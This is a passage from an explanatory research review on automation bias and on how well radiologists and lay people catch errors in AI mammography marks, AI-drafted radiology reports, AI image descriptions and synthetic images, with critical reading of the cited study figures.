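That loss matters more as AI improves. Reading first lowers h1 by 5 points. If the AI catches 90% of cancers, it catches nine for every one it misses, so reading first has to raise h0 by at least 45 points to compensate. In Taib's study, going back to unaided performance on the cancers the AI missed would raise h0 by only 32 points. Kunar's figures come from a different task and may not apply to radiologists, but they suggest that with a very good AI, reading first could reduce the total number of cancers found. A clinic might avoid the loss by requiring radiologists to look again at every marked region before rejecting it.

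The 2026 Milan study gives less reason to expect a benefit from having radiologists read a mammogram before they see the AI's advice. Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after making their own judgement.

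These two rates are not quite comparable. The 33.9% is a share of all first answers, including wrong ones, so it understates how often radiologists gave up a correct answer. If about 86% of first answers were correct, as they were without AI on the unaltered cases, the radiologists changed roughly 39% of those. Moving a rating to a neighbouring category is also a small change, and people might be slower to retract a cancer they had already marked.

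*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct independent judgement in 7% of cases, although AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The 7% rate is much lower than the rate for radiologists, but the studies used different definitions and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that pathologists are more resistant.

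Kunar's participants missed more cancers when they could choose whether to see the AI marks than when they always saw them after searching. A likely weakness of showing AI only on request is that a reader who has noticed nothing has little reason to ask for it. On-request AI may therefore help more with decision errors, where the reader already suspects something, than with search errors. In 2025, Gommers told RSNA that her team was comparing AI that appears as soon as the case opens with AI that appears on request.

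### Warnings, heatmaps and uncertainty

Warnings about rare targets did little in the experiments described earlier, but warnings about AI errors have had some success. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), Vicente and Matute asked people to classify images of tissue from patients with an invented disease. In one experiment, they told some participants that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others, equivalently, that it was right 80% of the time. Those told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions. A general warning about errors and biases also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone.

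In the third experiment, however, people who got both the warning and the AI's suggestions still made more errors than people who worked without AI. The task had a clear rule that participants could apply well on their own, so the AI's mistakes should have been easy to spot. Radiologists looking for a faint cancer are less able to check a suggestion that way, so a warning might protect them less.

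Training has a similar limitation. In a trial Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, have produced mixed results. In the Milan study, they roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to 17.8% when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last session, their third viewing of the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in a study by the Jabbour team, clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with a biased AI and 63.9% when the AI also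 explained its predictions, a difference that could be due to chance. A heatmap can reveal a bad reason for a suggestion, but it helps the radiologist less when the AI has missed the cancer altogether.

Another proposal is to show radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of each mammogram is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports that one such system achieved a sensitivity of 93% in research presented at the RSNA conference. Whether it reduces automation bias would depend on how it rates its reading when it misses a cancer. Radiologists will know to search those mammograms more carefully if the reading is rated unreliable, but a high rating will give them even more reason to accept that there is no cancer.

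Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. That would measure a, the share of cancers that the AI catches, but not h0, the share of its misses that radiologists catch. Measuring h0 requires cancers that the AI is known to miss. At one such cancer per 2,000 women, a clinic would have to screen 100,000 women to collect 50. It could measure h0 sooner by mixing such cancers from older records into its routine cases, as Evans's team did, and showing the AI's faulty output with each one.

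## Do radiologists catch the errors in AI-drafted reports?

CAD marks suspicious spots and leaves the report to the radiologist, whereas a vision-language model can write the whole report, including the normal findings. The radiologist must then check whether each line is true and whether anything is missing. Radiologists often finish sooner when they start from a draft. It is much less clear how many of the draft's errors they remove, because researchers have usually compared the finished reports without tracing which errors came from the draft.

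### From image to signed report

Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, describe the two main parts of a drafting model. In most recent designs, an image encoder cuts the X-ray into small patches, converts each patch into numbers and relates the patches to one another. A language model then uses those numbers to produce text one word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next word is, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

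P(report | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | word 1, image) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, image) × …

Each word therefore depends on the earlier words as well as on the image. Radiologists often write that there is no pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (leaked air that can collapse the lung). After "no pleural effusion or", the next word in a draft is very likely to be "pneumothorax", whatever the X-ray shows. This helps explain why false statements in drafts tend to sound like something a radiologist would write.

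Developers train the model on X-rays paired with the reports radiologists wrote for them, adjusting it to make those reports more probable. One widely used collection, MIMIC-CXR, has about 300,000 such pairs. This training does not by itself penalize a missed cancer more than an unusual choice of words, so some developers have added rewards for factual completeness.

Other systems work from a fixed list of findings. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) built one that detects 63 findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and turns them into preliminary text. With such systems, the radiologist has to add anything not on the list.

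The radiologist opens the case, looks at the images beside the draft, corrects the text and signs it. Even without AI, many radiologists start from a template that describes a normal patient and replace the lines that don't apply. In the opening example, the draft did not mention the nodule, but a template-based draft would probably contain a line such as "No consolidation or mass". The radiologist could check that line against the images, but would still have to search both lungs to do so.

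### How often are the drafts wrong?

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models on X-rays from a Seoul hospital's emergency department. The 478 patients had fever or respiratory symptoms, and each had a chest CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. Three chest radiologists graded the models' reports and the hospital's original reports without knowing who or what had written them.

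Graders recorded a hallucination in between 0.3% and 17.4% of gradings, depending on the model, but the researchers counted only content that cannot come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a measurement, the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier image. One draft mentioned a conversation with a physician. These phrases probably come from the models' training reports, whose authors often had an earlier image or had just phoned a colleague. An invented pneumothorax did not count, because an X-ray can show a pneumothorax. The range excludes ordinary false findings and omissions, so it greatly understates how often the drafts were wrong.

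The graders also used RADPEER, a scale radiologists developed to review one another's reports. Its worst grade, 3b, means an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. The table gives the share of gradings that were 3b and compares the reports with the CT scans for the two findings in the opening example. CT showed a nodule or mass in 112 patients and a pleural effusion in 202.

| Source of report | Grade 3b | Nodule or mass omitted | Nodule or mass invented | Effusion omitted | Effusion invented |
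|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 79% | 3% | 57% | 3% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 63% | 13% | 32% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 73% | 17% | 28% | 25% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 93% | 2% | 56% | 9% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 96% | 2% | 52% | 3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 99% | 1% | 79% | 10% |

Each "omitted" figure is a share of the patients who had the finding, and each "invented" figure is a share of those who did not. Many of the omissions are not perceptual misses, because CT reveals small nodules that an X-ray can't show. The radiologists' reports also had a median length of only five words, and a doctors' strike increased the workload during part of the study. But some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing the X-ray report, which would have helped them.

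The models need different kinds of checking. Someone editing MedGemma's drafts would have to delete many false effusions. Lingshu almost never reported a nodule, so an editor would rarely have to delete a false one but would need to check for missed ones. Clear language was not a sign of accuracy. Lingshu made the most serious errors, yet the graders found the language clear in 88% of their ratings of its reports, compared with 78% for the radiologists' reports.

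AIRead made fewer serious errors than the radiologists, but the study lists AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, among its affiliations. No radiologist edited any of the drafts, so the study can't show how many errors would have remained after editing.

In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and judged none of them to be at low risk of bias. The AI produced reports by itself in 66 of the studies, and clinicians worked with its text during drafting in only 15. In a large chest X-ray study by Hong and colleagues, graders found missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. They found false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively.

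A preference for AI reports is weaker evidence of their quality than a low error rate. In another study that Huang and colleagues describe, at least half of the raters judged the AI report to be at least as good as the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another, but both kinds of report still contained clinically significant errors.

### A trial with planted errors

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, came closest to testing whether radiologists remove a draft's errors. Three readers, a qualified radiologist and two trainees, reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from a normal template for half of the scans and from a draft for the other half. The researchers made the drafts by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4 insert the findings from the original human reports into a template. For half of the cases,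 they also had it add one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding.

The median reporting time was 573 seconds with the template and 435 seconds with a draft. The effect varied among readers, and one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.38 per report without a draft and 0.27 with one.

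Those averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample is too small for that to be reassuring. If we treat the errors as independent, the results are consistent with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more.

Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors remained in the signed reports, but their totals give a rough upper limit. If about 15 of the 30 edited drafts contained planted errors, there were between 15 and 45 such errors. The signed reports contained about eight significant errors of any origin. If all the planted errors were clinically significant, the readers must therefore have removed at least about half of them. Some may have been too trivial to count, however, and the radiologist who reviewed the reports may have missed others.

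The limit also covers false statements and omissions together, and the software probably made one easier to catch than the other. It highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, so an invented effusion would have stood out, while a line wrongly reporting no nodule would have looked like the normal text around it.

The researchers found no significant difference between the reports that started from faulty drafts and those that started from the template, but these groups were even smaller. Four of the study's seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of the four had co-founded.

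### Faster reports and rising acceptance

Larger studies give better evidence about speed. Hong's group timed radiologists on 758 chest X-rays in *Value of using a generative AI model in chest radiography reporting* (2025). Average reading time fell from 34.2 seconds without drafts to 19.8 seconds with them. The radiologists may have saved that time by typing less, which would be harmless, or by spending less time looking at the images. Neither the average time nor the overall quality of the finished reports can show how many draft errors they left in place.

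In a later study by Hong's group, radiologists accepted more of the drafts without changes over time. This could mean that they stopped making needless edits to correct drafts, or that they became less careful and accepted more faulty ones. To tell these apart, researchers would need separate acceptance rates for correct and faulty drafts.

Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in Illinois, developed a model that drafts X-ray reports and used it in routine care across 11 hospitals. A study of the model covered nearly 24,000 reports over five months in 2024, according to Northwestern University's announcement, *New AI transforms radiology with speed, accuracy never seen before* (2025). The announcement gives a productivity gain of up to 40%, but the average gain in documentation efficiency was 15.5%, according to Freeman's *Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting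 accuracy* (2025).

Accuracy did not fall, which is encouraging in a live service. But it could stay the same even if radiologists let through some of the model's mistakes, as long as they made fewer of their own. The study was also not randomised, so the cases with and without drafts may have differed in ways that affected speed or accuracy.

The researchers also had the model screen 97,651 studies for unexpected, clinically significant pneumothoraces. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports a sensitivity of 72.7% and a specificity of 99.9%. The model therefore missed more than a quarter of these pneumothoraces, and its drafts would presumably omit them too. It correctly flagged only 78, fewer than one per 1,000 studies, so the low-prevalence effect could make such omissions harder to catch.

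AI drafts don't always save time. Huang and colleagues describe a study in which a model drafted the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit it, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed about twice as many words. Some of the extra editing may have removed errors, though a hospital might count the result as a failure. In a brain MRI study, by contrast, AI assistance reduced reading time from 61 to 53 seconds and improved diagnostic performance.

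### Where readers look when the report is already filled in

Eye-tracking can help show whether readers save time by looking less. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of eight readers as they reported on 35 chest X-rays from intensive care. Four were beginners (two medical students and two new residents), and four were residents who had completed their training in X-ray reading. In the first session, they typed reports in their own words. In the second, they filled in a template with a menu for each finding, and in the third, an AI had already filled in the template.

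The AI was an image classifier that graded a fixed set of findings and did not write sentences as a vision-language model does. Readers could accept or change each entry, so their task was still similar to editing a draft.

The researchers compared the reports with the majority verdict of six experts using weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which larger disagreements about severity count for more. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

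| Reporting mode | Agreement with experts (kappa) | Time per X-ray | Beginners' gaze on the X-ray | Experienced residents' gaze on the X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.58 | 88 seconds | 28.4 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| Empty template | 0.60 | 37 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| Template filled in by AI | 0.71 | 25 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

Beginners spent less than a third as much time looking at the X-ray when the AI had filled in the report template as when they wrote free text. The more experienced residents' viewing time did not change significantly. Beginners' viewing time had already fallen much of the way with an empty template, and the further drop when the AI filled it in was not significant. The order was fixed, so readers had already seen the same X-rays twice before they used the AI, which also complicates the comparison.

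The AI alone scored 0.81, while readers using it scored 0.71. Readers would have matched the AI's score if they had left every entry unchanged, so on average their changes did more harm than good. The researchers had told them that the AI was a work in progress and could make mistakes, and six of the eight reported little trust in it. In this study, rejecting correct entries seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting wrong ones. Khoobi and colleagues did not separate the two, so we don't know how many of the AI's errors the readers corrected.

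The score also covered only the findings in the template, such as an enlarged heart, fluid and cloudy areas in the lungs, so a reader who missed a nodule like the one in the opening example would probably have lost no points. That nodule is in the upper part of a lung, and readers using the template, whether or not the AI had filled it in, tended to look less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs. This fits the earlier prediction that checkers will look for the topics a draft covers, although the study measured where readers looked and not what they missed in those areas.

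### The First Read evaluation

The largest reported comparison concerns First Read, a drafting system from the medical AI company Aidoc. Aidoc released preliminary results on 30 November 2026, reported in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists used a scale adapted from RADPEER to grade reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, without knowing which reports had started from a First Read draft.

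The reviewers found discrepancies that were likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports with First Read and 4.4% without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. The rates without AI are plausible because they are close to the 4% error rate that Waite and colleagues give for everyday practice. If the difference on CT is real, drafts would prevent about 2 faulty reports in every 100.

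Whether the drafts caused the difference depends on how cases were divided between the groups. If the radiologists who used First Read were more skilled or had easier cases, their reports would have been better anyway. No published paper yet appears to describe how the researchers assigned the cases or who funded the work. The headline rates also combine reports with correct and incorrect drafts, so they don't measure how often radiologists caught the system's errors. Aidoc has acknowledged that generative reporting can introduce errors and automation bias, according to Hall's *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

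First Read was still investigational when Aidoc released these results. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the chest X-ray version a Breakthrough Device Designation. This gives a company closer contact with the agency and a faster review, but not permission to market the product. MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting* states that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved First Read. Other drafting tools may have a different status.

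### Fewer errors overall, but how many pass through?

The best argument for drafts is that patients are affected by the finished report, regardless of whether a person or the AI made the original mistake. If drafts do cut serious errors on CT from 4.4% to 2.4%, a hospital could reasonably use them even if radiologists became worse at catching the remaining ones. But how safe it is to rely on that result depends on why the rate fell.

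Let d be the share of drafts that contain a serious error, and s the share of those that still contain one when the radiologist signs. Let n be the share of correct drafts that the radiologist makes wrong. The share of signed reports with a serious error is then

d × s + (1 − d) × n.

Suppose for simplicity that radiologists never introduce errors into a correct draft, so n is zero. A hospital where 12% of drafts are faulty and radiologists miss a fifth of them would then have the same final error rate, 2.4%, as a hospital where 3% are faulty and radiologists miss four-fifths.

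The second hospital would be in much more danger if the system got worse, for example after a software update or on a new type of scanner. If the share of faulty drafts rose to 12% and the hospital's radiologists still missed four-fifths of them, 9.6% of signed reports would contain a serious error, more than twice the rate without drafts.

Checking can matter even when drafts are very accurate. There is evidence against it. If only 3% of drafts were faulty, radiologists who signed every one unread would have a lower error rate than the 4.4% of those who worked without drafts. Khoobi and colleagues' readers also made the AI's entries worse on average. But a single error rate treats every serious error alike, and models can make mistakes that few radiologists would. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, Lingshu's reports mentioned none of the nine pneumothoraces, including a large one in a 26-year-old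 with chest pain. Even a quick look by a radiologist should catch many errors of that kind.

Measuring s alone would not show how much harm a draft does, because radiologists also miss findings when they work unaided. Researchers need to compare readings of the same difficult cases with and without the faulty draft. Taib and colleagues did this with mammograms and found that readers missed more of the cancers the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they worked without it. Acosta's pilot had nearly the right design for reports, but only ten of its cases had faulty drafts.

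A hospital that already uses AI drafts and keeps them alongside the signed reports could start by using software to list every sentence that radiologists changed. The list would include both errors that they corrected and correct statements that they made wrong. To find the errors that nobody changed, other radiologists would have to reread a sample of the images without seeing the drafts, perhaps with help from software that checks reports.

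## How well do people check AI image descriptions and AI-made images?

Checking a description of an everyday photograph should be easier than editing a draft radiology report, because anyone can see whether a sky is cloudy. Few researchers have measured how well people check such descriptions. The most direct evidence comes from two 2026 papers by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their volunteers almost always caught some of the false statements but usually missed others.

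### Obvious and elusive false statements

In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (April 2026), Pang, Cheng and colleagues collected false statements from a vision-language model and measured how hard each one was to catch. They told the model to describe photographs in exhaustive detail, speculate boldly and never answer "unclear" or "unknown". Forty volunteers then compared short statements with the photographs. Each false statement had exactly one wrong word. Volunteers had 15 seconds per statement to find the wrong word, or they could leave the item blank if everything seemed correct. Five volunteers judged each statement.

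*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used much the same method in November, with 65 volunteers and a 20-second limit. Both papers call a false statement obvious if at least four of the five judges caught it. They call it elusive if no more than two caught it, or if three caught it and the median response took longer than 12 seconds.

For a photograph of a boat under a cloudy sky, the false claim that the sky was cloudless was obvious, while the false claim that the boat was wooden was elusive, because only one judge in five rejected it. For a photograph of a boy and a goose, everyone rejected the false claim that it showed a toy gun, but only 40% noticed that the "blue candy" was a pacifier.

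The median response to the wooden boat took 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted the claim without much checking. But Pang and colleagues say the boat's material is hard to determine from the photograph. If the photograph doesn't show what the boat is made of, accepting the claim is not a perceptual miss, and the best answer would have been "I can't tell", an option the volunteers didn't have.

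Of the 2,036 false items in the November study, about 55% were obvious, 35% were elusive and 10% were neither. The researchers had prompted the model to guess, so ordinary descriptions may contain a different mix. The time limit may have made some errors look more elusive than they are.

With only five judges, the label on any single statement is rough. If 70% of people would catch an error, five judges chosen at random would label it obvious about 53% of the time and elusive at least 16% of the time.

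It would help checkers to know which kinds of statement tend to be elusive. The April paper associates elusive errors with fine details such as materials and the positions of objects. In November, however, the researchers sorted the errors by what the wrong words referred to, and obvious and elusive errors had very similar distributions. The toy gun and the candy, for example, are both objects, but the candy may be harder to reject because it is a plausible mistake for something that is there. Plausibility also seemed to matter when physicians read radiology reports, since they overlooked a misplaced eye examination far more often than a line from *Doctor Who*.

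### How training changes the errors that remain

The November paper also tested whether training a model changes how easily people catch its errors. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely. They compared three versions of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a small vision-language model, including the base model and one trained further with rewards only for accuracy.

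The third version's training also penalised errors that people find hard to catch. In simplified form, the reward for each answer was

1 if the answer was correct, and −k × (1 − a) if it was wrong.

Here a is the share of human judges who had judged the item correctly, and k sets the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer about the toy gun would carry no penalty because every judge rejected it, while a wrong answer about the wooden boat, which only 20% rejected, would carry a penalty of 0.8k. During training, k rose when the average risk from hard-to-check errors was above a set budget and fell when the risk was below it.

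All three versions then described the same photographs, and the researchers picked out 100 sentences containing false statements from each version. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its photograph, without knowing which version had written it. They caught 70% of the false statements from the base model, 60% from the version trained only for accuracy and 77.2% from the version trained with the penalty. They were also slowest with the accuracy-only version, at 13.2 seconds per sentence, compared with 12.4 for the base model and 11.8 for the version trained with the penalty.

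A model's remaining errors can become harder to catch even if it never learns to deceive people, because training may first remove the errors that are easiest to catch. On the researchers' test questions, accuracy-only training reduced errors on obvious items by 58% and on elusive items by 36%, so elusive errors made up a larger share of those that remained.

The same explanation doesn't account for the 77.2%. Training with the penalty reduced errors by 61% on obvious items and 48% on elusive ones, so elusive errors still made up a larger share than in the base model. That should have made the errors harder to catch, but people found them easier to catch. Writing a free description may produce different errors from answering test questions, or chance may have played a part, since the paper gives no confidence intervals for the catch rates.

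Ten participants and one small model are a narrow basis for a general claim about training. The catch rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary checking, because about 91% of the sentences were false (100 false for every ten correct) and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. The results exclude the correct sentences, so there is no false-alarm rate, and someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 100%. A general readiness to object could have raised the rates for all three versions, but it can't easily explain the differences between them, because the same ten people judged all three.

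The selection of sentences may have raised them too. The researchers could include only the false statements they had noticed, so the test left out any they missed. Participants also saw one sentence at a time, which told them where to look, and nobody asked them to find omissions.

### Fewer errors that are harder to catch

As with draft reports, the share of outputs with an undetected error is the error rate times the miss rate, so a lower catch rate does not necessarily mean more errors get through.

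The table is an illustration that combines results from two tasks in the November paper. The error rates come from the test questions, and the miss rates come from the sentences that the ten participants judged.

| Version of the model | Error rate | Miss rate | Errors per 1,000 answers | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.3% | 30.0% | 393 | 118 |
| Trained for accuracy only | 22.7% | 40.0% | 227 | 91 |
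| Trained with the penalty as well | 21.0% | 22.8% | 210 | 48 |

Accuracy-only training makes each remaining error harder to catch, but the model makes 166 fewer errors, so 27 fewer get past the checker. The checker would have to miss more than 52% of the remaining errors to let through more errors than with the base model.

Training with the penalty reduces undetected errors to 48, although the model is only slightly more accurate than after accuracy-only training. Almost all of the improvement comes from the higher catch rate, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If people had also caught 60% of this version's errors, 84 would have gone undetected.

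The error rates are high because the test questions focus on things that models get wrong. If a model erred in 1% of its answers, a checker who missed 90% of those errors would let through only nine per 1,000 answers. So for the number of errors that get through, accuracy usually matters more than how easily people can catch the remaining errors. But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A checker will probably notice an invented gun, while a wrong label on a medicine bottle could be harder to notice and more dangerous.

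### Which visual errors have faded?

Results from the small models in the Fudan studies are a poor indication of how often leading models misdescribe a picture. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. It used 200 images, half from a standard collection of everyday scenes and half from films. The film images showed complicated social situations, such as a boy laughing and yelping while a nurse gives him an injection.

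Twenty people described each image, and another 50 chose the best descriptions. The top choice for each image became the standard. The researchers measured how close each model's description came to it in meaning and sorted the errors into five types:

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The model doesn't detect a relevant object | It misses a flashlight |
| Recognition | The model detects an object but misidentifies it | It takes a wall lamp for a second gun |
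| Hallucination | The model describes something absent that is not a misidentified object | It adds a frisbee |
| Scene understanding | The model recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | It recognises a hospital ward but doesn't mention it |
| Spatial dependence | The model relies on different parts of the image from people | Covering one area changes its description but not a person's |

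The four older models described the film images much worse than the everyday scenes, and their descriptions of the film images were worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones. The five newer models did about equally well on both sets, and their descriptions came close to the top-ranked human ones. The films may have been in the newer models' training data, but the models also did well on 100 similar images that the researchers had never posted online.

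The first four types of error had almost disappeared in the newer models. Spatial dependence errors became less common on the film images but hardly changed on the everyday scenes over the decade. Descriptions with these errors also had the smallest drop in similarity to the human standard. Descriptions with no identified error averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for those with a spatial dependence error and 0.38 for those with a hallucination.

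These results do not show that long descriptions are nearly free of errors. Murlidaran and Eckstein asked the newer models for a single sentence about what might be happening and told them to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene. For their blinded test, the Fudan researchers asked for about five sentences full of small details, which gave the model many more chances to be wrong. The decade study also counted an omission only when the missing object appeared in the best human description, so anything that both people and the model overlooked did not count.

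Several of these error types resemble kinds of missed findings in radiology. A model that recognises the hospital ward but leaves it out of the description seems to have made something like a decision error. However, the researchers sorted the newer models' errors by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a person standing next to a wall was holding anything. Such a question directs the model to part of the image, so it may find an object that it had not detected when it wrote the description. The researchers also did not sort the errors in the human descriptions into the same categories, so the study can't show that models and people fail in the same way.

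Only the test for spatial dependence directly compared how people and models use an image. The researchers covered about a third of each image at a time, in three positions, and compared how much the descriptions changed. Using only three positions per image makes the measure noisy, but the result suggests that models sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do. A checker might therefore not look at the part that caused the model's error.

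Murlidaran and Eckstein caution that models that describe scenes well do not necessarily match people at every visual task. They cite other research in which models struggled with orientation, counting and spatial relations. A checker could easily miss errors in these details when the rest of the sentence is accurate.

### Can radiologists recognise a synthetic X-ray?

AI can make the image as well as the text. In March 2026, Mickael Tordjman and his colleagues published a study of whether radiologists notice AI-made images. It had three phases with 17 radiologists from six countries, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

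In the first phase, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that ChatGPT had generated 77 of the images. Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed that some were AI-generated. With so few radiologists, the true share who would notice could be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

In the second phase, the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and asked the radiologists to sort real X-rays from synthetic ones. Average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others.

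The third phase used chest X-rays from RoentGen, a model built to generate them, and the radiologists' average accuracy was 70%. RSNA's press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of their scores, but the abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval for the average, so individual scores probably varied more widely.

Synthetic X-rays often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs, but real patients can have smooth bones too. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that one in five synthetic X-rays escaped detection. If that applies to the ChatGPT images, the radiologists' 75% accuracy means they also called about 30% of the real X-rays synthetic.

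Images from newer generators seem harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones from newer OpenAI and Google models. The radiologists identified 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays. They identified 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person, and 56.1% of those generated from text alone.

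Part of the difference from Tordjman's study is that Wang's radiologists were more reluctant to call an image synthetic. They wrongly gave that label to only 7.6% of the real X-rays. Averaging their accuracy on real images and on synthetic images gives 68.7%, compared with 75% in Tordjman's study, a much smaller gap than the one between the detection rates. They did not know that four-fifths of the images were synthetic, so they may have been reluctant because they assumed that most were real.

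### Everyday images

Results for lay people vary even more. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online game and found that people were right 62% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), participants were right about 85% of the time on both real and AI-made portraits.

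Accuracy varies partly because some generators' images are harder to detect. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people to each distinguish ten real photographs from ten synthetic ones. The photographs were of the kinds that appear in consumer disputes, such as damaged cars and spoiled food. Overall accuracy was 64.8%. People identified 93% of the images from the easiest generator and 48.5% of those from the hardest.

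The people tested also wrongly rejected 35.8% of the real photographs, including more than half of the real receipts. A merchant who relied on such judgements would refuse many honest claims. In the same test, four vision-language models never rejected a real photograph, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the images from the generator whose images people found hardest to detect.

### Why judging authenticity is a different task

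*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* separates two problems in radiology: a model may misread a real image, or the image itself may be synthetic. Solving one does not solve the other. "An open bottle stands beside the kettle" would correctly describe the photograph of the open bleach bottle even if the photograph were synthetic, and calling the bottle closed would be false even if the photograph were real.

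A person checking an AI image description compares its claims with the image, so they usually know what to look for. Someone deciding whether an image is AI-made usually has no original for comparison. Wang and colleagues found that radiologists who had missed synthetic X-rays recognised some of them when they saw them beside real ones.

Some synthetic images may be good enough to show no visible sign of their origin. Failing to recognise one is then not a perceptual miss, and looking longer would not help. In Tan's study, accuracy was 72.0% for the fastest fifth of responses, which took a median of 12 seconds, and 60.6% for the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. People probably spent longer on the harder images, so this doesn't show that haste improves accuracy, but the extra time evidently did not make up for the difficulty. RSNA's release recommends attaching a cryptographic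 signature when a technologist takes an X-ray, which would let a hospital check the image's origin without relying on visual inspection.

The 75% for synthetic X-rays is accuracy on an even mix of real and synthetic images, whereas the 70% for the base model's false statements is the share that lay people caught, with no penalty for rejecting correct sentences. The two scores therefore aren't comparable, and they don't show that radiologists recognise synthetic X-rays better than lay people catch false descriptions.

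Someone doing one of these tasks won't reliably do the other unprompted. The radiologists in Tordjman's study examined the X-rays closely enough to give diagnoses, but most did not report that some were synthetic before the researchers told them.

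## Does a second reader help?

A single checker missed errors in every task described so far, so an obvious remedy is to have two people check each output. In radiology's version, called double reading, two readers interpret the same case and a rule settles any disagreement. Double reading is standard in many European breast screening programmes, and in some of them AI now does one of the two readings. How much a second reader adds depends mainly on whether the two readers miss the same things and who decides when they disagree.

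### Forms of double reading

A second reader can work independently or see the first reader's opinion. Working independently prevents the first reader's mistakes from influencing the second, but it also means the second reader can't build on the first reader's findings. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that European guidelines used to recommend hiding the first opinion, while the latest version makes no recommendation outside research studies.

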